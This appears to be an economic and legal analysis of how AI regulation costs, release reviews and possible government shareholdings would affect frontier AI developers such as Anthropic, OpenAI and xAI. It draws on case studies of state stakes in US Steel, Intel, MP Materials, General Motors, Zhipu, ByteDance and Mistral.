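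Economists often argue that regulation helps big companies because the cost of complying doesn't grow in line with sales. Suppose a developer needs 50 people to handle its legal duties, at $500,000 each. That $25 million would be 0.04% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, 5% for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and 50% for one with $50 million.

Lawmakers have dealt with much of this by exempting smaller companies. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and most startups build on other companies' models instead of training their own above the EU's threshold. The EU's maximum fine is harder on small developers because it is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore more than 3% for a company with less than €500 million in turnover, and 30% for one with €50 million, although regulators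 are supposed to keep fines proportionate.

The argument that oversight favors the largest companies is stronger for release review, mainly because the review framework is secret. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), the White House showed the framework to selected technology companies in August but generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than two dozen groups from the left and right argued that this could entrench the biggest labs. They gave no figures, but a startup can't prepare for a test if it doesn't know what the test covers. A startup with one product would also have nothing else to sell during a 30-day wait, while OpenAI could keep selling its older models.

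So far, though, the government has used its powers mainly against the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic had to limit their best models in June, while any competitor with a slightly worse model could keep selling it. The cost of computing is also a far larger barrier to new competitors than any of these rules. A new company that can raise the billions of dollars needed to reach the frontier can probably afford 50 compliance staff.

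### Setting the costs against the help

| | Best available figure | What kind of figure it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost: 13-day limit on GPT-5.6 | Less than $1.4 billion, probably much less | Upper limit from OpenAI's total sales |
| Cost: EU fine | Up to about $1.5 billion for Anthropic in 2027 | Legal maximum |
| Cost: California or New York fine | $1 million to $3 million per violation | Legal maximum |
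| Cost: security, vetting and limits on research | None | Companies don't publish it |
| Help: faster tax deductions | About $260 million per $10 billion of chips | Calculation for a profitable owner |
| Help: Virginia's sales tax exemption | $928 million in one year | Official total for all data centers |
| Help: federal land and faster permits | None | Depends on how much time they save |
| Help: loan guarantee | $350 million a year on $10 billion | Hypothetical |

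If Anthropic's cloud suppliers bought $100 billion of chips and passed on half the benefit of faster tax deductions, Anthropic would gain about $1.3 billion. That would probably cover the cost of lawyers, paperwork and a short release review, but not the losses from a research restriction that kept its next model from improving, or from a review that lasted months while a competitor's model was on sale.

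The help and the costs also reach different companies. Google owns data centers and has taxable profits, so it can use most of the tax relief directly. OpenAI rents much of its computing and makes losses, so it depends on its suppliers to pass on the benefit, yet it was the one that had to hold back a model. Cheaper electricity makes a model less expensive to train, but the developer still needs to be able to sell it.

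## Does a government stake bring control?

A government that helps a developer get land and power might want a say in what the company does. Owning shares would give it little influence, because the leading developers have arranged their votes so that outside shareholders have very little power. A government with 5% of Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI's owner could not choose a single director. The US government has more control over US Steel, where the president holds one share with no economic value.

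### Who decides at Anthropic

In an ordinary company, each share carries one vote, shareholders elect the board, and the board hires and fires the chief executive. Anthropic divides these powers among five classes of stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
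| A | Public investors and co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
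| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Selling more Class A shares doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1%, so they can keep control even after giving away most of their wealth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that public investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter."

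The trust has seats for five trustees, none of whom may have a financial stake in Anthropic. The current four are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Some of them have close ties to government, but the government didn't appoint them and can't remove them. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

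Anthropic's trustees can't order the company to withhold a model. The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trust can advise the company and replace the directors it elected, who supervise the people deciding whether to release a model.

The trust is less secure than its majority of board seats suggests. Its designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers, and that the required majority would grow over time. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. A government that wanted to influence the board would therefore do better to persuade the founders than to buy shares.

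### Counting the votes

Suppose the government received 5% of Anthropic's Class A shares, the same proportion that OpenAI has discussed giving. Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general vote, so the government would have about 2.5%. With half of the Class A shares, it would have about 25%.

The founders' share has two weak points, however. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. It also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days. In either case, the government's share of the general vote would double:

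| Government's share of Class A | Usual share of the general vote | Share if the founders deadlock or their special share lapses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 100% | 49.9% | 100% |

These figures assume that everyone votes. Many small investors don't, so half of the Class A shares would probably be a majority of the votes cast once the founders' share was gone. A government with half the shares could gain a lot of power just by waiting for the founders to retire, while one with 5% would still have very little. But the government could not elect the trust's directors in any of these cases, and the trust's share does not expire.

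Half of the Class A shares would also let the government immediately block changes to Anthropic's charter that would harm that class. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, gives each class of shares a separate vote on such changes. The government couldn't get its own changes passed, however.

Anthropic could also give away shares without giving away votes. According to Lichtenberg, its Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million non-voting Class N shares, or roughly 5% of Anthropic. They would be worth about $70 billion at the IPO price of $83. This stake is close in size to the gift OpenAI has discussed, but it carries no ordinary votes and the government doesn't own it. The Sanders bill would require shares in every class as well as board seats, so it would threaten the founders' and trust's control in a way that a 5% gift would not.

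Amazon and Google have great influence over Anthropic, even though their shares carry no votes, because they supply its computers and sell its models. The government's influence likewise comes mainly from what it can provide or withhold, and 2.5% of the vote would add very little to it.

### OpenAI and xAI's owner

A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The foundation owned only 26% of the company when the structure took effect in October 2025, so its control comes from special voting rights rather than the size of its stake. Microsoft owned about 27% but had no right to appoint a director.

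A government with a 5% stake would presumably have no such right either. The campaign group Not For Private Gain notes that the foundation isn't the only party that can fire directors, so other shareholders might be able to remove one if enough of them agreed. But the foundation would then choose the replacement.

Governments already have some influence over OpenAI's structure without owning any of it. The company spent nearly a year negotiating its restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Delaware's Kathy Jennings got OpenAI to agree that its Safety and Security Committee would stay with the nonprofit and could halt a model's release. That power is much more useful than any that 5% of the shares would bring. However, the nonprofit and the company had almost the same directors, who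 might be reluctant to use it against their own chief executive.

Outside shareholders have even less control over SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that Elon Musk had 85.1% of the votes when the company first published its plans to go public. Fortune (2026) described a letter in which shareholder funds complained that only Class B votes could remove Musk from the top jobs, so he could not be removed unless he voted for it himself.

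At SpaceX, the government would bargain with one person, who could accept or refuse its demands without asking anyone else. At Anthropic or OpenAI, an official might persuade the chief executive and still have to deal with the trust or the foundation.

### One share in US Steel

In June 2025, President Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy US Steel for almost $15 billion on the condition that the American company issue a golden share. It is a single share of "Class G" stock, which the holder can't sell and which brings no economic benefit, according to the law firm Cravath. It lets the government appoint one independent director. It also gives the president a veto over a long list of decisions, which Fortune (2025) and Newsio (2025) set out. Without the president's consent, US Steel can't:

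- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name or reincorporate abroad
- move production or jobs out of the United States
- close factories, with particular protection for the Granite City plant in Illinois through 2027
- cut employees' base pay through 2030
- reduce or delay $10.8 billion of planned investment
- buy an American business that competes with US Steel or its suppliers.

Three months later, the company planned to shut down the Granite City plant, and Trump used the golden share to stop it, according to Paoli (2025). The government paid nothing toward the cost of keeping the plant open. If it had owned 50% of US Steel, it would have borne half of any loss.

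Spotlight PA (2025) reported that the charter requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump" by name while he is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce Departments afterward. The White House said the share belonged to whoever was president, but the wording seems to give later presidents less direct power. In November 2025, Trump delegated the day-to-day use of the share to William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department official. David McCall, president of the United Steelworkers union, said Trump had gained "a startling degree of personal power over a corporation."

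A golden share in a frontier developer might let a government veto plans to move training abroad, publish a model's weights, cut security spending or sell the company to a foreign owner. The government could use such vetoes to prevent some dangerous decisions, but not to make the developer build something new or remove a safeguard it wanted to keep.

A veto over changing a plan is more like an order to carry it out. US Steel can't delay its promised investment, even if steel prices fall. This would be worse for an AI developer, because its plans go out of date quickly. Suppose Anthropic had promised to spend $50 billion on a data center and a year later found a way to serve the same customers for $30 billion. It would need the president's permission to save the other $20 billion, and the president might want something in return.

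### Other rights that need few shares

A government could get some influence over a developer without a golden share or a large holding. The main options give it quite different things:

| Right | What the government gets | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board observer | A place at meetings and usually the board's papers | No vote, and the company can often exclude observers from sensitive discussions |
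| Contract term | A say over how the developer supplies a product the government buys | The developer can give up the contract |
| Security agreement | Rules on data, technology transfers and who may be a director | The government needs a foreign investment or similar deal to review |
| Lender's consent right | A veto over decisions such as taking on more debt or selling a data center | It usually ends when the borrower repays the loan |

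A board observer can have more power than the title suggests. Zico Kolter attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer, but also chairs the foundation committee that can halt a release, and so probably has more power over releases than most of the voting directors.

Contract terms are the least intrusive way for a government to get what it wants, as long as the developer can refuse them. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" threatened Anthropic's whole business only when officials tried to punish the company for refusing.

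### What the law allows

Almost no federal law expressly lets an agency take shares in a private company in return for a grant, contract or permit. The Trump administration has instead relied on broad wording that doesn't forbid it, as Lawfare explained in August 2025. The possible routes fit a frontier AI developer rather badly:

- Foreign investment review. The government can impose conditions on a foreign takeover that threatens national security, which is how it got its share in US Steel. A foreign fund that buys a small, passive stake in OpenAI would usually give it much less to work with.
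- The CHIPS Act. The Commerce Department used its broad contracting powers under this law to turn Intel's grants into shares. The grants are for making chips, so a company that only trains models wouldn't normally receive one.
- Title III of the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon seems to have used this for its deal with MP Materials, a mining company, which gave it shares and warrants amounting to 15%. The law covers "critical technology," which could plausibly include AI, but the government can spend only money that Congress has already provided.
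- The Development Finance Corporation. Congress expressly allowed this agency to buy minority stakes in 2018. But its job is to promote economic development around the world, so a stake in a San Francisco company would be a stretch.

With a gift like OpenAI's, the government would not need money to buy a stake. But money that agencies receive normally goes into the general Treasury, so Congress would still have to create any fund that paid the stake's proceeds to citizens.

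A larger stake might conflict with the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, under which an agency may acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorizes it. The government could argue that it wants OpenAI's shares as an investment, not to turn OpenAI into an agency. That argument is fairly convincing for a 5% stake, but it would be much less so if officials chose most of the board and told the company what to build.

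The Supreme Court has also said that Congress must clearly authorize executive branch decisions of vast economic significance. It could apply that principle to stakes worth tens of billions of dollars that rest on vague wording in an old law.

These limits matter only if somebody sues, and a company that has just agreed to a deal is unlikely to. A competitor, a company that lost a license because it wouldn't hand over shares, or a shareholder whose holding shrank could sue, though all would face procedural obstacles. Anthropic now has many public shareholders who might object if it gave away 5% of the company for nothing. OpenAI has fewer owners, and most probably want to stay on good terms with the company.

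### Orders without shares

In June 2026, the government stopped Anthropic from selling two models and got OpenAI to limit a third model, without owning a share in either company. A 5% shareholder couldn't have done either, because the founders would have outvoted it at Anthropic and the foundation's directors could have ignored it at OpenAI.

A court can cancel a government order, as Judge Lin did with most of the February measures against Anthropic. Golden shares mostly avoid this risk, because a company that has written the government's veto into its own charter would find it harder to persuade a judge that the veto is unlawful. With a golden share, the government also wouldn't have to show that a decision was dangerous before blocking it. Officials who keep losing in court have some reason to want a golden share, even if they can already issue orders.

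An ordinary stake would add much less. It could give the government information, but Anthropic already has to publish its finances, and the voluntary release review lets officials test models before release, something shareholders normally can't do. A board seat would give the government earlier news of the company's plans, but a director generally can't pass confidential information to an agency without the company's permission.

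A stake mainly adds a financial return. If Anthropic's value rose from $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion, a 5% holding would gain $80 billion. That may be a good reason to want shares, but it has little to do with control.

### Giving the state something to lose

A developer might offer the government shares in the hope of making it less willing to harm the company. If the government owned 5% of Anthropic at $1.6 trillion, an action that halved the company's value would cost the government $40 billion. An action like the June export order would cost it very little. Even if Anthropic's estimated $270 million of lost sales had all been profit, the government's share would have been $13.5 million.

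A stake might therefore discourage a lasting boycott, but not a short order based on a security concern. Even the $40 billion may not matter much to the people deciding. The Pentagon's own budget would not fall, and a president would probably care more about losing a public argument than about a paper loss to the Treasury.

The government already had something to lose when it attacked Anthropic in February, because the Pentagon couldn't immediately replace Claude. That dependence didn't stop the designation, though it may have encouraged officials to keep negotiating afterward.

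If a stake did make officials more cautious about punishing a developer unfairly, it would also create the conflict of interest that opponents of state ownership warn about. Nobody has found a type of share that discourages bad orders without also discouraging good ones.

A golden share lets a president block a profitable decision without losing any money. Non-voting shares give the government no say in the company's decisions, but the government loses money if their value falls. A private investor would therefore much rather the government hold non-voting shares than a golden share.

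### Directors who must serve the public

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations, so their directors have to consider more than shareholders' profits. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity."

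A government's wishes don't appear on that list, and some would conflict with it. Suppose the government asked Anthropic to offer a model that speeds up drug discovery only to Americans. Directors would have to consider the lost foreign sales, the patients abroad who might benefit, and the company's purpose, which refers to humanity rather than one country. They could properly agree if they thought wider access was too dangerous, but not just because a shareholder had asked.

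Delaware law gives directors a lot of freedom. It treats them as having met this duty if they are informed, have no conflicting interest and make a decision that some reasonable person could approve. A board could probably accept or reject the Pentagon's terms for using Claude without breaking the law. The duty therefore helps directors resist the government if they want to, but doesn't require them to.

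A director appointed by the government would still owe loyalty to the company, and could lose legal protection by voting as the White House instructed. The director's safest course would often be to stay out of decisions about government contracts, export rules and release reviews, the decisions the government would care about most.

Shareholders can sue if they think directors have failed to balance these interests, but customers and the general public can't. At a listed company such as Anthropic, Delaware law requires the people suing to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, the government would need only about 24,100 shares to argue in court that Anthropic was neglecting humanity, though it would probably lose because the standard is lenient towards directors.

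The terms Jennings announced set a stricter rule for OpenAI's directors on safety and security questions, barring them from considering shareholders' financial interests at all. If a public fund owned 5% of OpenAI and complained that delaying a risky model would shrink citizens' payments, the directors would have to ignore the complaint. The rule applies only to the company's directors, so a regulator deciding on the same model could still take the payments into account.

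## How companies with a state shareholder have fared

A government that owned 5% of a frontier AI developer would have little control over it, but the stake could still affect the company's earnings and value. Companies with a state shareholder do somewhat worse on average than private ones, especially when politicians direct the investment and the stake is large. But small stakes have sometimes helped companies that were short of money.

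### State and private owners compared

Economists often measure a company's performance by its return on assets, which is its yearly profit as a percentage of the value of everything it owns. In a meta-analysis, *Does Ownership Identity Matter?* (2018), Wang and Shailer pooled the results of many studies of ownership and performance among listed companies in emerging markets. Government ownership was associated with worse performance and private ownership with better, though the link with government ownership had weakened over time. They also found that studies that didn't properly separate cause from effect gave biased results.

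The link between state ownership and company performance varies a lot from country to country. Iwasaki, Mizobata and Muravyev pooled 877 estimates from 29 studies of Russian companies and found that ownership by any level of government went with worse performance. But Iwasaki and Kočenda (2017), in *Are some owners better than others in Czech privatized firms?*, pooled 1,171 estimates from 34 studies and found that Czech private owners did no better than the state, while foreign owners did much better. Iwasaki and Mizobata (2018), in *Post-Privatization Ownership and Firm Performance*, got a similar result for foreign owners across Central and Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, using 2,894 estimates from 121 studies. Foreign owners often bring money, technology and experienced managers, so what an owner contributes may matter more than whether it is public or private.

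VanEssen, Sauerwald and colleagues (2020), in *State ownership, political ideology, and firm performance around the world*, covered 131 countries over 53 years and found that the effect of state ownership depends heavily on the government's ideology and on how capable and constrained the state is. An average over all those countries is therefore a poor guide to what one American administration would do with shares in OpenAI. Many of the companies in this research were also old factories with too many workers, a problem not usually associated with AI labs.

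Research on minority stakes is more relevant, and some of it is more favorable. *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder* (Lazzarini and Musacchio, 2011) studied 296 listed Brazilian companies between 1995 and 2003, some of which sold shares to the national development bank. It used fixed effects, a method that in practice compares each company with itself before and after the purchase. Return on assets and investment in buildings and machinery both rose after the bank bought shares. In a later version with the same title, Inoue, Lazzarini and Musacchio found that the extra investment came from companies that had good projects but couldn't raise enough money for them.

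The benefits were much smaller for companies that belonged to large business groups, whose controlling owners might use the money elsewhere. They also shrank as Brazil's institutions developed. So the state's money seems to have helped mainly because private investors weren't supplying enough capital.

### Which companies a state chooses

All of this research has a selection problem, because governments don't buy shares at random. Suppose a typical company earns 6% on its assets, and the government buys only into failing companies that earn 2%. If the investment raises their return to 3%, the state-backed companies will still be half as profitable as the typical company, even though the stake helped them.

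The error can also go the other way, because a development bank that buys into companies already about to grow will appear to have caused the growth even if it contributed nothing. Fixed effects remove lasting differences between companies, such as a better location, but they don't remove this bias, which comes from when the bank chose to buy. Companies that fail may also drop out of the data, which makes the group's results look better than they were.

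Critics of state ownership also choose examples that suit their case. R Street Institute blames the German government's stake in Deutsche Telekom for the country's slow broadband. It also blames political interference for a production crisis at Airbus that delayed the A380 airliner by more than two years. Airbus's parent company took an initial loss of $7 billion. But Airbus, with state backing, broke into a market that Boeing had dominated, and R Street accepts that private investors had not produced a European challenger. The A380 delay is good evidence that politicians can cause a company to make expensive mistakes, but not that Airbus would have done better, or even existed, without state involvement.

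### The share price when a state fund buys

An event study avoids some of these problems by covering a few days instead of many years. Researchers take the change in a company's share price around an announcement and subtract the change expected from the wider market's movement. The remainder is called the abnormal return.

*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) compares 1,018 share purchases by sovereign wealth funds between 1980 and 2012 with 5,975 purchases by private financial investors. The average abnormal return was 0.84% when a state fund bought and 4.82% when a private investor did. Most of the gap arose because state funds preferred larger and more profitable companies. After allowing for this and for differences between the deals, a gap of 1.31 percentage points remained, or about $13 million for every $1 billion of a company's value. Fotak's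 survey of other studies gives a gain of 1% to 3% when a state fund buys, against about 5% when a private investor does.

The gap was larger when a fund under close political control bought a big stake, and when the fund took a board seat. It was smaller for funds that were more independent of their governments, most notably Norway's. Over the next three years, return on assets and sales growth also fell compared with companies that had attracted private investors. Bortolotti and colleagues matched similar deals to account for selection, but matching only controls for differences that researchers can observe. If state funds tended to buy just before growth slowed for some other reason, matching would not correct for that.

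A state shareholder also affects what lenders charge. In *Government ownership and the cost of debt*, Borisova, Fotak and colleagues (2015) examined company bonds in 43 countries from 1991 to 2010. State ownership was usually associated with higher borrowing costs, perhaps because lenders expected politicians to push companies into bad investments. It was associated with lower costs during financial crises and for companies likely to get into financial trouble, because lenders then cared more about a possible rescue. This weakens R Street's prediction that lenders would treat a government stake as a guarantee. Lenders might do so for an AI developer that was running out of money, but a healthy one could pay more to borrow.

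### Intel

Intel was struggling when the US government bought a stake. It had missed the shift to smartphones, lost out to Nvidia in AI chips and fallen behind Taiwan's TSMC in manufacturing, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *America, Incorporated*. On August 22, 2025, Intel announced that the government would get 433.3 million shares, a 9.9% stake, at $20.47 each. The government paid with $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded Intel but not yet paid out.

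Intel's shares closed at $24.80 that day, according to CRN's *Intel’s US Equity Deal*, so the government got $10.7 billion of shares for $8.9 billion. The cost to other shareholders depends on what would have happened to the grants without a deal. If Intel would have received all the money anyway, those shareholders gave up almost $10 billion for nothing. If the government would never have paid, they gave up less than $2 billion, and Intel got cash it badly needed. The cost was probably somewhere in between, because the grants came with conditions. The deal released Intel from many of them and ended the government's right to share in profits from an earlier $2.2 billion in grants.

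Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in a video that the company didn't need the grant, according to *Intel warns US stake could hurt international sales, future grants* (Reuters, 2025). *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents in which a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to mistake the talks for a negotiation. According to the minutes, the board found the terms unattractive, but it approved the deal two days later. A shareholder, Richard Paisner, is suing the directors for giving in to "extortion." Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won the immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on December 10.

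The voting terms favor Intel's management. Under the agreement described in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government has no board seat and must vote for the board's nominees and proposals. It can vote as it likes only on a few matters, such as an attempt to end Intel's relationship with the government. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, this would strengthen a board that had already failed shareholders. The complaint seems fair, because a 9.9% block that always supports the directors makes it harder for anyone else to replace them.

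The government also received warrants to buy about 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. It can exercise them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies, falls below 51% within five years. At a share price of $57.40, exercising them would earn the government about $9 billion at other shareholders' expense. The warrants therefore discourage Intel from selling the loss-making foundry, though they don't give the government a formal veto.

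Intel warned investors about several other risks:

- Sales outside the United States made up 76% of its revenue in 2024, and foreign governments might impose new restrictions on a company partly owned by Washington.
- Other governments might stop giving it grants, or ask for shares in return.
- Congress, a court or a later administration could decide that the deal was unauthorized.
- The Commerce Department can change the agreement without Intel's consent to comply with new federal law.
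- Other companies might be less willing to merge with it or make similar deals.

Private investors also put money into the company, although the government's stake doesn't explain all of it. CFA Institute's *How US State Capital Is Reshaping Strategic Supply Chains* (2026) credits the stake with attracting $2 billion from SoftBank and $5 billion from Nvidia. But SoftBank announced its investment on August 18, four days before the government's deal, when the talks were known only from news reports. The government may have encouraged Nvidia, which agreed to invest in September, but Nvidia also got an agreement to develop chips with the company and paid $23.28 a share, less than the market price.

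Intel took longer to attract customers. It announced the first outside customer for its 18A-P manufacturing process on November 18, 2026, and named Microsoft as a buyer of its chip packaging, according to EconoTimes' *Intel Shares Rise 5.38% After 18A-P Customer, Microsoft EMIB Plans*. The Commerce Department's lawyer had told Intel to consider how valuable the administration's support could be with customers, but nobody outside the companies knows whether that support helped secure these deals.

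| | Intel share price | Value of 433.3 million shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price the government paid | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| August 22, 2025 | $24.80 | $10.7 billion |
| June 22, 2026 (record close) | $140.94 | $61.1 billion |
| November 6, 2026 | $56.28 | $24.4 billion |
| November 27, 2026 | $57.40 | $24.9 billion |

The government has made about $16 billion on paper from its Intel stake, assuming it receives all the shares. Intel releases some of them only as a defense program pays out. Intel's share price has more than doubled since the day of the deal but has fallen 59% from its June peak.

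Most of this probably had little to do with who owned the company. Phillips (2026) notes in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* that shares in the chip designers Arm and Marvell also set records in June and then fell by 60% and 55%. Intel's data center revenue grew 78% in the third quarter of 2026 as demand for AI computing rose. A government stake of this size does not seem to have stopped Intel's shares from rising with the rest of the industry. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that traders had made a lot of money by following the government's investments, but that strategists expected more scrutiny from Congress and the courts.

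### A price floor at MP Materials

MP Materials mines and processes rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and wind turbines. In July 2025, the Pentagon bought $400 million of the company's stock under a deal that could give the Pentagon a 15% stake. The other parts of the deal were probably worth more to the company than the stock purchase.

The Pentagon promised MP at least $110 per kilogram for ten years for its main product, an oxide of neodymium and praseodymium. The market price was then about $60, partly because China produces so much. Once MP's new magnet plant is running, the government will get 30% of any excess over $110.

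| Market price per kilogram | What MP receives | What the government pays or gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $60 | $110 | Pays $50 |
| $110 | $110 | Nothing |
| $150 | $138 | Gets $12 |

If the market price were $60, the price floor would cost the government $300 million a year on 6,000 tonnes, roughly MP's planned annual output. At that rate, the government would spend as much on the floor in 16 months as it had on the shares.

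The Pentagon also committed to buying all the magnets from the new plant for ten years, with a guaranteed minimum profit before interest, tax and depreciation. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs then provided $1 billion to build it. A guaranteed buyer lets a bank work out in advance whether the plant can repay a loan. Selling shares raises money once but doesn't make future sales more certain.

Jefferies' *When Washington Takes a Stake* compared MP with Lithium Americas, in which the government got a 5% stake by restructuring an old loan. MP's shares had risen by more than 60% since its deal, while Lithium Americas' shares had fallen by about half, as investors treated its deal mostly as dilution. The comparison makes plain equity look slightly worse than it should, because Lithium Americas' shares had almost doubled in a day on news of the talks and so had further to fall, and because lithium and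 rare earths are different markets.

For an AI developer, the equivalent of MP's deal would be a long-term government promise to buy computing or model use. A commitment of $5 billion a year for ten years would total $50 billion, more than four times the sales Anthropic had under contract at the end of June. Lenders would probably value it far more than a government shareholding. But a ten-year floor on token prices would be a bad deal for taxpayers, because the price of a given level of AI ability tends to fall quickly. The government would do better to commit to a total amount of spending and let the price change.

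### General Motors after 2009

General Motors is the best-known American example of the government taking a large stake that it meant to sell. The Treasury put about $49.5 billion into the company and received 61% of the new shares in the 2009 bankruptcy. The Obama administration had already forced out the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, but it said that as an owner it would vote only on major matters such as electing directors.

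The state still placed limits on GM. A Treasury official had to approve top executives' pay, which GM's next leaders said made recruitment harder, and the company couldn't own corporate jets. The government also made a costly exception for GM by letting it keep past tax losses that a change of ownership would normally have restricted. Ford, which had not taken a government rescue, didn't get this help.

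GM returned to profit in 2010 and sold shares to the public that November at $33. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, when the price was about $41. Investors who bought in the public offering had gained 24%, while the wider American stock market had risen about 50%. But Ford's share price was roughly unchanged over the same period, so state ownership probably doesn't explain why GM lagged behind the market. A month after the Treasury sold its last shares, GM announced its first dividend on ordinary shares in more than five years.

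The Treasury recovered about $39 billion and lost more than $10 billion. In return, it kept a large employer and its suppliers going during a recession. Private investors accepted pay limits and the expectation that the government would sell a lot of shares, which tends to hold down the price, partly because the arrangement was temporary. Neither OpenAI's proposal nor Senator Sanders's bill has an end date, so investors could not expect the state's involvement to end in four years.

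### Zhipu

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019 and trains the GLM family of models. Its investors include the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent and several local state funds. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on a blacklist that prevents American companies from selling it advanced chips and other controlled technology without a license. The department accused it of helping to modernize China's military.

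Much of the local state money arrived after Zhipu's trouble with American suppliers had begun. In March 2025 alone, Zhipu raised more than 1 billion yuan ($137 million) from investors including Hangzhou state funds, 500 million yuan from a state company in Zhuhai and 300 million yuan from Chengdu. American rules were by then restricting US investment in Chinese AI, so state funds were partly replacing investors that could no longer buy. Because of this selection effect, someone who simply compared companies with and without state shareholders might wrongly blame state ownership for Zhipu's supplier trouble.

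In January 2026, Zhipu listed in Hong Kong, raising HK$4.35 billion ($558 million) at a valuation of about $6.6 billion. This was roughly twice its valuation in the last private round, so the state funds had a paper gain, though Chinese law barred them from selling for a year. Investors paid more than 100 times annual revenue for a company that had spent about seven times its revenue on research in 2024, so its state shareholders and the blacklist evidently didn't deter them.

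MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, listed a day after Zhipu at a similar valuation but, unlike Zhipu, was not on a US blacklist. Its shares doubled on their first day of trading, while Zhipu's rose 13%. The two companies also had different customers. MiniMax earned most of its revenue abroad and sold mainly to consumers, while Zhipu sold much of its work to Chinese institutions that run models on their own computers. Investors may simply have preferred MiniMax's business.

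The city governments hoped for local investment and a supplier of AI that the US government couldn't cut off. Zhipu said the Hangzhou money would help it serve companies in the surrounding province. Private shareholders got a company with steady access to Chinese public money but a limited choice of chip suppliers. Within days of listing, Zhipu released an image model trained entirely on Huawei chips.

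### China's one-percent stakes

The Chinese state has much more direct influence over some larger internet companies through what it calls special management shares, which work like golden shares. A state-backed fund usually gets them by buying about 1% of a subsidiary.

In April 2021, a state-backed fund paid 2 million yuan, about $300,000, for 1% of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A similar investor got a board seat at a Weibo subsidiary and a veto over some decisions about content and future funding. In January 2023, a fund linked to the internet regulator took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. ByteDance now makes one of China's most popular chatbots, but its reported deal covers a subsidiary behind its Chinese news and video apps.

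The state gained a say over content inside ByteDance at almost no cost. Private investors lost very little of their share of the profits but accepted a government director they couldn't remove. The company's annual revenue still grew from about $62 billion in 2021 to a reported $155 billion in 2024, so the arrangement did not prevent rapid growth.

The effect of these shares is hard to separate from that of Chinese regulation in general. Alibaba's shares lost more than 60% of their value between October 2020 and January 2023, after regulators stopped the listing of its financial affiliate, Ant, and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power. Almost all of that fall came before the state fund bought its 1%. By then, some investors saw a special management share as a sign that the worst was over.

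An American golden share would be more open to challenge, because a company in the United States can sue the government and has some chance of winning. The share the president holds in US Steel has a similar structure but concerns factories and jobs. Neither case provides much evidence about the effect on a company's value, because both came with other large changes.

### Mistral

France chose a much lighter approach with Mistral, a Paris company that trains models and releases many of them for others to download. The state investment bank, Bpifrance, joined Mistral's first funding round in 2023 and larger rounds in 2024 and 2025, but private investors led all of them. In September 2025, the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion of a €1.7 billion round, which gave it about 11% of Mistral and a seat on its strategic committee. Mistral was then worth €11.7 billion, twice its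 value in the 2024 round.

Bpifrance's exact stake isn't public, and Mistral has not announced any special veto for it. France has benefited from the relationship in other ways, including an agreement to use Mistral's models on French-controlled computers, which the armed forces ministry announced in January 2026. France can also use its investment rules to block a foreign takeover of an important AI company, even if Bpifrance owns no shares in it.

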